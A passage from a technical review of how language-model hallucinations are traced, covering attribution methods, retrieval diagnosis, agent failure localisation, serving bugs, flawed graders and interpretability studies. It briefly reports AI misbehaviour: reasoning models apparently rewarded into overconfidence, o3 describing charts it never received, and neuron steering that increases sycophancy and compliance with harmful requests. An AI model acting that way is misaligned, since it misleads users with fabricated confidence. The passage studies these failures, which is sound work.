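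They measure the association between a subsequence $s$ in the prompt and a statement $o$ in the output as

$$\Psi(o, s) = \log \frac{P(o \text{ in output} \mid s \text{ in prompt})}{P(o \text{ in output})}$$

If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of those whose prompts contained the subsequence, $\Psi$ would be $\log 20$, or about 3. A value of zero means no association. If subsequences act independently, the log-probability of a statement is its baseline plus the sum of its associations with everything in the prompt. When a false answer has a much higher total than the true one, the model gives the false answer confidently. If both totals are near zero, as they might be for Adam Kalai's birthday, the answer is close to random. Words in ordinary language don't act independently, so the sum is more useful for thinking about errors than for calculating their probability.

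To trace an error, the algorithm creates 512 variants of the prompt by replacing randomly chosen tokens with similar ones, so that "born" might become "died" or "married". It runs the model on all of them and scores each original token by how much more often the false statement appears when that token is kept than when it is replaced. It then takes the 20 highest-scoring tokens, pairs each with another token from the prompt, scores the pairs, and continues with longer combinations.

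In the main example, the team gave GPT-4o the address of a paper on the preprint server arXiv and asked for a summary. The model had no web search and instead summarised "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous machine learning paper. The algorithm traced the error to fragments of the address, including "xiv", "/pdf" and "141". When the team replaced the rest of the prompt with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o still named the Adam paper. The number in an arXiv address starts with the year and month, so "141" fits every paper from the last three months of 2014, including Adam. Adam's address probably appeared in GPT-4o's training data far more often than most others from those months.

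This explains why GPT-4o named Adam instead of another paper, but not why it summarised a paper it couldn't open. Pasting in the text of the right paper would probably have fixed the error, but changing the digits probably would not have.

In a broader test, Sun and colleagues kept half of each prompt, filled the other half with anything from random tokens to fluent sentences, and measured how often the model repeated the same false statement. When their algorithm chose which half to keep, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the statement 46.5% of the time. When the best standard method chose, scoring each token's importance separately, the rate was 19.8%. For the smaller Olmo-7B, the rates were 42.5% and 27.5%.

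The results differ between subjects much more than the averages suggest. On numerical questions, even the standard methods reproduced 54 to 58% of the Llama model's errors, perhaps because so few answers were plausible that the same wrong one often returned by chance. The results for biographies are more convincing, with the new method reproducing 29% of errors and the standard methods 4.9% or less. The comparison also favours the new method, because that method searches for tokens that reproduce an error when the surrounding text changes, which is almost exactly what the test measures.

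A bigger limitation is that reproducing an error with a trigger doesn't show that the model would answer correctly without it. The model may give another false answer instead. Anyone using the method for diagnosis should therefore also change only the trigger and check whether the right answer appears.

### When a tempting answer beats the facts

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that models make even though they have all the information they need. A typical question says that a car wash is 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. They presumably know what a car wash is for, but the association between short distances and walking seems to outweigh that knowledge. Removing the distance from the prompt, a form of prompt ablation, could test this. If the model then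 recommends driving, the mention of 50 metres was a cause of the error.

The team calls this inference misalignment and derives it from how often patterns occur in pretraining. In simplified form, their result is

$$\frac{P(\text{tempting answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{prompt})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi(\text{tempting pattern})}{\pi(\text{right pattern})}$$

where $\pi$ is the frequency of each pattern in the training text. If "short distance, so walk" were ten times as common as "car wash, so drive", walking would be at least about ten times as probable an answer. But the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two patterns, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments are better evidence.

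The larger experiment has 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists and a final fact that rules one of them out. Along with the question, the model gets only the two names and has to choose one. Two separate questions then test whether it knows the deciding fact about each scientist. If it answers both correctly after choosing the wrong scientist, it probably had the knowledge but failed to use it. In a control condition, the prompt includes full profiles of both scientists.

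| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Share of names-only errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |
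| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |

The profiles removed nearly all the errors, but only the separate questions can show whether the models lacked the facts or failed to use them. Complete ignorance was rare. In every setting, the model answered both questions wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors. Partial ignorance still mattered, since Claude with low thinking chose the wrong scientist 40% of the time when it missed at least one of the two facts, compared with 19% when it knew both.

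More thinking helped Claude most when it already knew the facts. Calculated from the table's percentages, its errors when it knew both facts fell from about 424 to 66, while its other errors fell from about 275 to 116. This resembles the WikiProfile result, in which thinking mostly helped a model recall facts it had already encoded.

Models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply preferred whatever was more frequent in their training text. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the harmful associations are narrower, for instance between a person and a particular award. Another possibility is that models have more information about famous people, which makes them easier to rule out. The team couldn't test either explanation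 because it had no access to the training text.

A second set of 500 questions resembles the car wash example. In one, a payroll department scans receipts, while a toll agency requires the original for a refund, so the user should give payroll a copy. A model chose the original. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Gemini helped write the scientist questions, and GPT and Claude helped produce the everyday ones, so neither set can be used to rank the models reliably.

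### Did the search fail, or the answer?

In a system with retrieval, most faults can be located by checking whether the search fetched the passage the model needed and whether the answer followed what the search fetched. For example, if a shop's policy page allows refunds for 30 days but its chatbot tells a customer the limit is 14, the search may have missed the policy page, or the answer may not have followed it.

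| | The answer follows the fetched text | The answer departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| **The search fetched the policy page** | The page itself is wrong or out of date | Generation fault: the model misread or ignored the page |
| **The search missed the policy page** | Retrieval fault: another page mentions 14 days | Retrieval fault, and the model filled the gap instead of declining |

An engineer can check the diagnosis by putting the right page into the prompt by hand. If the chatbot now answers 30 days, improving the search should help. If it still answers 14, it may be relying on something it learned in training instead of the page. Changing the page to say 45 days would test that, because a model that relies on the page should then answer 45.

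Companies sell tools that automate part of this diagnosis. Databricks' customer guide *Step 5. Identify the root cause of quality issues* describes software that uses language models to judge whether the fetched passages are relevant, whether the response is grounded in them, and whether it is correct. The software then labels each failure as a retrieval or generation problem. One listed failure is a model that ignores poor search results and answers from its training.

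The guide rates retrieval as good if more than half of the passages are relevant, which is a rough measure. Five passages about refunds can all be relevant without mentioning the time limit, and the tool would then attribute a retrieval fault to generation. If the search returned the policy page and nine useless ones, the tool would rate the retrieval as poor even though the model had all the necessary information.

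*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test. A context is sufficient if someone could use the information in it to give a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the test works without an answer key, but an outdated policy page also counts as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 human-labelled examples.

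The team used it to sort questions from three standard datasets. In one, Musique, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context even with the passages that the dataset supplies. A researcher who assumed the passages contained the answers would therefore blame the models for many failures that came from the documents.

Large models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave some wrong answers even when the retrieved context was sufficient, and they usually did this more often than they declined to answer. In some of these "errors", the answer key contradicted the document. In others, the model failed to combine facts from several passages. Joren and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of a substantial number of errors, so sorting errors by whether the context was sufficient narrows down the possible causes but doesn't always identify the right one.

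The models also answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They had often learned the answer in training, and sometimes they could guess, for instance when asked which of two bands had more members. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that the search worked. A developer who examines only wrong answers will miss many retrieval faults, and these may cause wrong answers later, when customers ask about something the model hasn't learned.

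Adding documents also made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But the models also answered many questions wrongly when the documents were insufficient, and the team suspects that having any text makes them more confident. Newer models probably behave differently, so the comparison is worth repeating before relying on these rates.

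### When an input is missing

Sometimes the document or image that a prompt refers to never reaches the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a test in which the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Its reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

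If a chart upload fails without warning and the model describes the chart anyway, the user would think the model had misread it. A developer might then try to improve the model's vision, which wouldn't help. The first thing to check is a record of exactly what text and images the model received.

Removing an input on purpose is also a useful test when the model has received all its inputs. If a model gives the same answer about a chart with and without the image, it probably didn't get the answer from the image. It may have guessed or, if the chart is from a published paper, remembered the text around the chart.

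OpenAI suggests that reasoning models can learn to be overconfident during training because overconfidence earns a higher reward. The missing-image test is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. In the test, o3 answered confidently without an image, but o3 and GPT-5 differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in their results to one part of their training.

### Finding the first wrong step in an agent's run

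An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web, opening files and running code. The result of each step becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a false statement in the final report may come from an error made dozens of steps earlier. For example, if an agent opens last year's accounts by mistake, the total will be wrong even if every later calculation is correct.

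The most direct way to find the source is to return to a suspected step, replace it with a correct action, and let the agent continue from there. Its later choices vary by chance, so engineers should repeat this several times. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error in this way. They write $Z = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z = 0$ if it succeeds, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ for the run after correcting the action of agent $i$ at step $t$. The error is decisive if

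$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z\big(\tau^{(i,t)}\big) = 0$$

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest counts as decisive. The definition is less strict than it looks because it also adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". If everything after the first mistake is correct, the run will usually succeed, so the first mistake will usually count as decisive. It may count even if the agent would have recovered from it without help.

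Rerunning an agent can be slow, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Researchers therefore often ask people or language models to read the log and name the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

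The team then tried three ways of having GPT-4o find the mistake in a log. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table averages the results over two types of system, with and without giving GPT-4o the right answer to the original task.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
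|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

All three methods found the right agent more often than chance, but the best accuracy in finding the right step, 14.2%, was hardly better than guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero. Two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, didn't solve the problem either. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a baseline rather than the limit of current models.

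Even inaccurate methods can help a developer decide where to look. In one mature system with a fixed team of agents, the method of reading the whole log came within five steps of the labelled mistake 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failures in that system. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even if the diagnosis of each run is unreliable.

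Low accuracy may also be partly due to the labels. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) examines a Who&When run in which the label marks an early step where the agent lacked information. The agent could still have completed the task after that step. Later steps contributed more to the failure, and a content filter error also interrupted the run. A model that named one of the later problems would score zero under the benchmark's rules, although its diagnosis might be more useful.

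A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this by creating failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators insert an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. They know which step caused the failure because they changed it themselves. The benchmark has 12,326 such runs, covering both single agents and teams. However, the inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves, which may be subtler or build up over several steps.

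Other researchers are trying to reduce the need for labels or make the search more precise. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) compares each step with examples from other failed runs, and the only label it needs is that the run failed. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores every step and selects the one with the lowest score. *AgentHallu* (2026) applies the same kind of test to hallucinations in agents.

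The instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) are a sensible starting point for a developer with one failed run to explain. They tell a language model to choose the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but made a mistake anyway, and to ignore later steps that only repeat or amplify it. The condition about information separates the agent's mistakes from errors in its tools. If a search tool returned the wrong year's accounts under the right title, the problem began before the agent first used them.

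### When the serving software is at fault

The same model can also give worse answers because of the software that runs it. This software sends each request to a server, divides the calculation among many chips, and chooses tokens according to the model's probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September of that year.

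The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but the share rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change on 29 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had far more trouble than others.

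The second fault gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable token from consideration.

That third fault could turn a correct answer into a false one. Suppose a model gives the right month of someone's birthday a probability of 90%. If the software drops that token, it has to choose a wrong month instead. The model has learned the month and the prompt elicits it, so neither more training nor a better prompt would address the cause. Anthropic reported a general decline in quality and didn't count false statements, so the effect on hallucinations is unknown.

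These faults were hard to find because they looked like ordinary variation. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on what other operations ran and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

An earlier repair had also hidden the compiler bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround that stopped this. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the compiler bug, a second and deeper cause, was still in the code.

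Engineers can test for a serving fault by changing the hardware while keeping the model, prompt and sampling settings the same. Anthropic's engineers found that the faulty operation gave correct results on ordinary processors. Customers can't usually choose the server, but they can sometimes run the same model through another company's cloud. That comparison would have helped in this case, because the second and third faults didn't affect outside platforms and the first affected far fewer requests there. Errors that cluster by date or session rather than by subject are also a reason to suspect the software.

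### When the test is wrong

Some answers that benchmarks count as hallucinations are correct. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at IBM, where the company used a language model to grade how well four other models answered questions from supplied documents.

The first clue was that several models failed on the same part of the benchmark. Models that did well on similar datasets did poorly on this one. The team then compared the grader's scores with human experts' scores and found disagreements. It re-examined the reference answers, adjusted the grader to match the experts more closely, removed unreliable measures and added more graders.

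| Model | Correctness before | Correctness after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.2-8B | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Granite's shortfall from a perfect score shrank from 0.26 to 0.10, so more than half of it seems to have come from the test. Training the model on its "failures" would have taught it to imitate some bad reference answers. All four models' scores rose by 0.14 to 0.16 and their ranking stayed the same, which suggests that a flawed benchmark can rank models correctly while greatly exaggerating how often they are wrong.

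The team changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from better reference answers and how much from better grading. Scoring the same responses after each change would have separated the two. Llama-3.3-70B also graded the responses while being one of the models tested, although its gain was no larger than Granite's. Anyone who revises a test after seeing disappointing scores may be tempted to fix only the mistakes that lowered them.

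A grader can also give full marks to an incomplete answer. One of the IBM questions was about how a company applies different methods to estimate the medical costs it still has to pay. A good answer had to cover both the most recent two months and the months before them. A human expert noticed that one response left out the method for the earlier months, but the grader gave it full marks for correctness and completeness. The reference answer included only the fact that the method depends on the month, so a grader that relied on it was unlikely to detect the omission.

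OpenAI had a similar problem with MultiChallenge, a benchmark of longer conversations. In a footnote to its GPT-5 announcement, OpenAI says that the default grader, GPT-4o, frequently scored responses wrongly and that a reasoning model did much better on the samples OpenAI inspected. Regrading responses with a second model takes little effort, and the cases where the two graders disagree are good ones for a person to check.

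Agreement among the models under test is less reliable. If four of them give the same answer and the key has another, the key may be wrong, but the models may also have learned the same misconception from the same websites, so someone has to check the original source. It also makes sense to check some accepted answers, because reviewing only the rejected ones can only raise the models' scores.

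## What happens inside the network when it gives a false answer?

With an open model, researchers can record the activations while the model processes a question, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. This could reveal, for example, whether a model that gives a wrong birthday has confused two people or has nothing stored about either. Almost all of this research uses open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. These are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, so the details may not apply to those systems.

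### Four tools and one question

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, when the player Wilson Brown was born. No such player exists, and the model declined to answer, saying it had no access to personal details such as birthdates. But it gave LeBron James's birthplace as Akron, Ohio.

To find out why the responses differ, researchers examine the residual stream, a list of numbers that the network keeps for each position in the text. Every attention and feed-forward layer adds its output to the list:

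$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the list after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is what the attention layer adds, and $m^{(l)}$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer will be false. To build one, a researcher records the residual stream for many questions, marks each answer as true or false, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

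$$P(\text{false}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out high for false answers and low for true ones. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that goes along with false answers. The evidence is only correlational, because the network may not use that information. If most of the false answers were about obscure players, the probe might simply have learned to detect obscure names.

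Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would have an AUC of 1.

Activation patching provides causal evidence. A researcher asks the model a question about LeBron James and saves the activations. The researcher then asks the same question about Wilson Brown, but replaces the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the answer for James, the activations at that place affect the output. Repeating this across the network produces a map of which places affect the answer. The map doesn't show what the activations represent, because James and Brown differ in everything the model associates with their names. It also doesn't show where an engineer should edit the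 model to correct a fact.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed list of numbers, which researchers call a feature or a direction, and $a_j$ is how active that feature is. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number of features in use, so nearly all the $a_j$ are zero for any given text. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and name it, for example, "unfamiliar person". The name is an interpretation based on correlations and can be wrong.

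Steering tests such an interpretation by adding more of the feature while the model runs:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha d_j$$

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened a feature that normally activates on familiar names, Gemma answered that Wilson Brown was a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. The feature therefore has a causal effect on the answer. But the increase was about twice the size of the residual stream, so it may have put the network in a state that ordinary text never produces.

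### Missing knowledge or the wrong choice?

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used patching to find where recall breaks down. It built on earlier research which found that models recall a fact in two steps. When the model processes the subject's name, lower feed-forward layers add what the model has learned about that subject. Higher attention layers then select the piece that answers the question and move it to the position where the answer begins. For a question about which country Paris is in, the lower layers might add France, the Louvre and the Seine, and the higher layers should select France.

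The team tested three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on tens of thousands of fill-in-the-blank prompts. They used the "logit lens" to see what the lower layers had added. This method converts an intermediate activation into token probabilities as if it were the network's final output. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary after any layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the knowledge but selected the wrong answer. Otherwise, they concluded that it lacked knowledge about the subject.

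| Model | Correct answers | Errors attributed to missing knowledge | Errors attributed to wrong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

These categories resemble encoding and recall failures, but the test for whether a model has the knowledge is lenient. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and a model might rank "France" among them for any European city without having learned which country the city is in. The results for Pythia and GPT-J also call for caution, because the two models answered about equally well but their errors appear to have almost opposite causes. They may fail in different ways, but the logit lens may also work better on one network than on the other. Yu and colleagues warn that the lens is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

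Their patching experiment provides more direct evidence. They added random noise to the subject's name and kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the true answer to its original wrong one. They then copied individual activations between the noisy and normal runs. The lower feed-forward layers had the largest effect in errors attributed to missing knowledge, while the upper attention layers had the largest effect in errors attributed to wrong selection.

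When garbling a name with noise improves the answer, it probably does so by weakening a link between the name and the wrong answer, since noise can't supply a missing fact. In the selection errors, the subject was strongly linked to both the right and wrong answers, but more strongly to the wrong one (an average score of 1.69, compared with 1.17 for the right one). Noise reversed the model's preference in 55% of attempts for these errors, compared with 14% for errors attributed to missing knowledge. In some "selection failures", the model may therefore have learned a misleading association, whether or not it had also learned the fact.

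Uncertainty doesn't seem to distinguish the two kinds of error well. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain when they lacked knowledge, but by their averages the models were slightly more certain in those cases. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when a model is less certain, was 4.54 for errors from missing knowledge and 4.76 for selection errors.

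### How a familiar name can lead to an invented fact

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly could still decline, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why it gives a wrong answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for the cause in how models process familiar and unfamiliar names.

They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and the team discarded the rest. They then searched the sparse autoencoders for features that separated the two groups. The score of feature $j$ was

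$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the share of names on which the feature was active. A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find general features, the team ranked each one by its lowest score across the four subjects.

The features that best distinguished known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the non-existent "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown names were active more often on these songs, and the features for known names less often.

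The team then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Increasing the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time. It could even make the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. To test the opposite, they changed the model's parameters so that no layer could add this feature to the residual stream. For each matrix $W$ whose output goes there, they subtracted the part that points along the feature's direction $d$:

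$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

The altered model refused far less often, which suggests that the feature contributes to refusals in normal use, not only when researchers amplify it.

Increasing the known-name feature, the experiment that comes closest to reproducing a real hallucination, reduced refusals only slightly. The invented birthday for Wilson Brown is therefore a more extreme result than was typical. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

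Attention seems to be part of the mechanism. Each attention layer has several heads that move different kinds of information, and some heads in the upper layers carry facts from a name to the position of the answer. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even when the name was known, while steering with the known-name feature increased it. The features therefore seem to influence how strongly the model draws on what it has learned about the name, as well as whether it declines to answer.

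Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan's, suppress that default. The model can hallucinate when a name is familiar but it doesn't have the fact being asked for. For example, the name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model can't answer the question. Lindsey and colleagues checked their accounts by suppressing and adding features, but their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is unclear how many hallucinations this mechanism explains.

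DeepSeek-V3 may have invented birthdays for Adam Kalai instead of declining because it recognised his name. Kalai's name appears on many computer science papers, so the model could easily recognise it without having learned when he was born. Nobody has reported looking for this mechanism in DeepSeek-V3. If the explanation is right, the model should decline more often when asked about a researcher who doesn't exist, which would be easy to test. If it does, training it on more facts about computer scientists could make the problem worse by making more names familiar.

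These features have less influence on how a model describes its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only a little.

### Can activations reveal whether an answer is true?

When a model answers instead of declining, its activations might still differ between true and false answers. Ferrando and colleagues found one such feature in an earlier Gemma chat model. It was active on text about unknown or undisclosed things, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation, and it predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. That is clearly better than chance, but the feature still fails to distinguish many false answers from true ones.

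Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. A model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago may say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. The same link would produce a correct answer to a question about where he taught law. The network retrieves a strong association with Obama in both cases, so its activations may look much the same.

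To test this, the team gave 12,293 prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, because it depended heavily on the name. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama 3 produced 1,406 associated hallucinations, about 16% of its errors, and 7,381 unassociated ones.

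They then trained separate classifiers to distinguish each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.

| Information used | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
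| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes detected unassociated hallucinations well, but so did page views, which contain no information about what happened inside the network. Much of the probes' success could therefore come from detecting obscure subjects. On associated hallucinations, page views and answer probability were useless, and even the best probe was unreliable. The results for Mistral were similar.

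Part of this similarity comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They labeled an error "associated" if blocking attention affected it as much as it affects a typical correct answer, so attention was bound to look similar in the two groups. They acknowledge this and point out that disrupting the activations at the subject's name and at the last token gave the same pattern. That result is further evidence of the similarity, although these activations are not fully independent of attention.

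Associated hallucinations probably matter more in practice than their 16% share suggests. Among answers about the least popular subjects, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. People presumably ask chatbots about popular subjects more often, and probes are most likely to miss associated hallucinations.

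The distinction also predicted how well a model could learn to decline. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to answer 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. One would expect this if the model had little internal information to distinguish false associations from true ones.

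A developer who relies on a probe should test the probe separately on errors about well-known subjects, because it can score well on average and still fail almost completely on those errors.

### Are there hallucination neurons?

Other researchers have looked for the source of hallucinations in individual neurons. A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer. When active, it adds its own fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than one in a thousand neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is false.

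They asked models questions from TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For each neuron $j$ and token $t$, they measured how large the neuron's contribution was compared with the output of its whole layer:

$$\text{contribution}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert y_{j,t} \rVert}{\lVert y_t \rVert}$$

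They averaged this over the tokens of the answer itself and, separately, over surrounding words such as "the answer is". A classifier then had to pick out the answer tokens of false responses from everything else. Including the surrounding words helped to exclude neurons that are simply active on any text. The team fitted the weights $\theta$ by minimising

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

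The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

Across six models, classifiers based on these H-neurons identified false answers to TriviaQA questions with 70 to 84% accuracy, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers based on the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron classifiers usually worked on other kinds of question too. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", five of the six achieved 72 to 97% accuracy. For the sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neuron classifier achieved 43% and the random-neuron classifier 51%.

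Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect behaviour by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. With higher factors, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and comply with harmful requests. The trend was uneven, and in some models compliance fell at certain factors. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for, and that hallucination is one result.

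This result is interesting because the team selected the neurons using trivia questions but found effects on quite different tasks. But none of the four tests measures false answers to ordinary factual questions. Following the supplied text can also be desirable, since a system with retrieval should do so when its documents are right. The obvious test would be to suppress the neurons and count false answers on TriviaQA, but an improvement there would not be independent evidence, because Gao and colleagues had already used TriviaQA accuracy under suppression to help choose the penalty strength, and thus which neurons to include.

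They also claim that the neurons originate in pretraining. The classifiers they trained on chat models also worked on the corresponding base models, with an AUC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. In most of the models, later training changed these neurons' parameters less than those of other neurons. This is good evidence that the pattern exists before fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish that the neurons cause false answers in the base model. Later training could also change the neurons' effect without altering them, by changing how other parts of the network use their output.

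#### What happened when another team tried it

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the neuron selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. Detection still worked. In Gemma, classifiers using 4 to 9 of the model's 348,160 neurons achieved an AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions that people had typed into a search engine.

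The particular neurons selected were much less important than their name suggests. Of the 22 examined in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small differences in the data can change which one it keeps. Resampling the training questions produced sets of neurons with an average overlap of 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets. A penalty that spreads the weight over similar neurons ranked at most a quarter of the original selection among its top choices. No neuron was selected on all three sets of questions.

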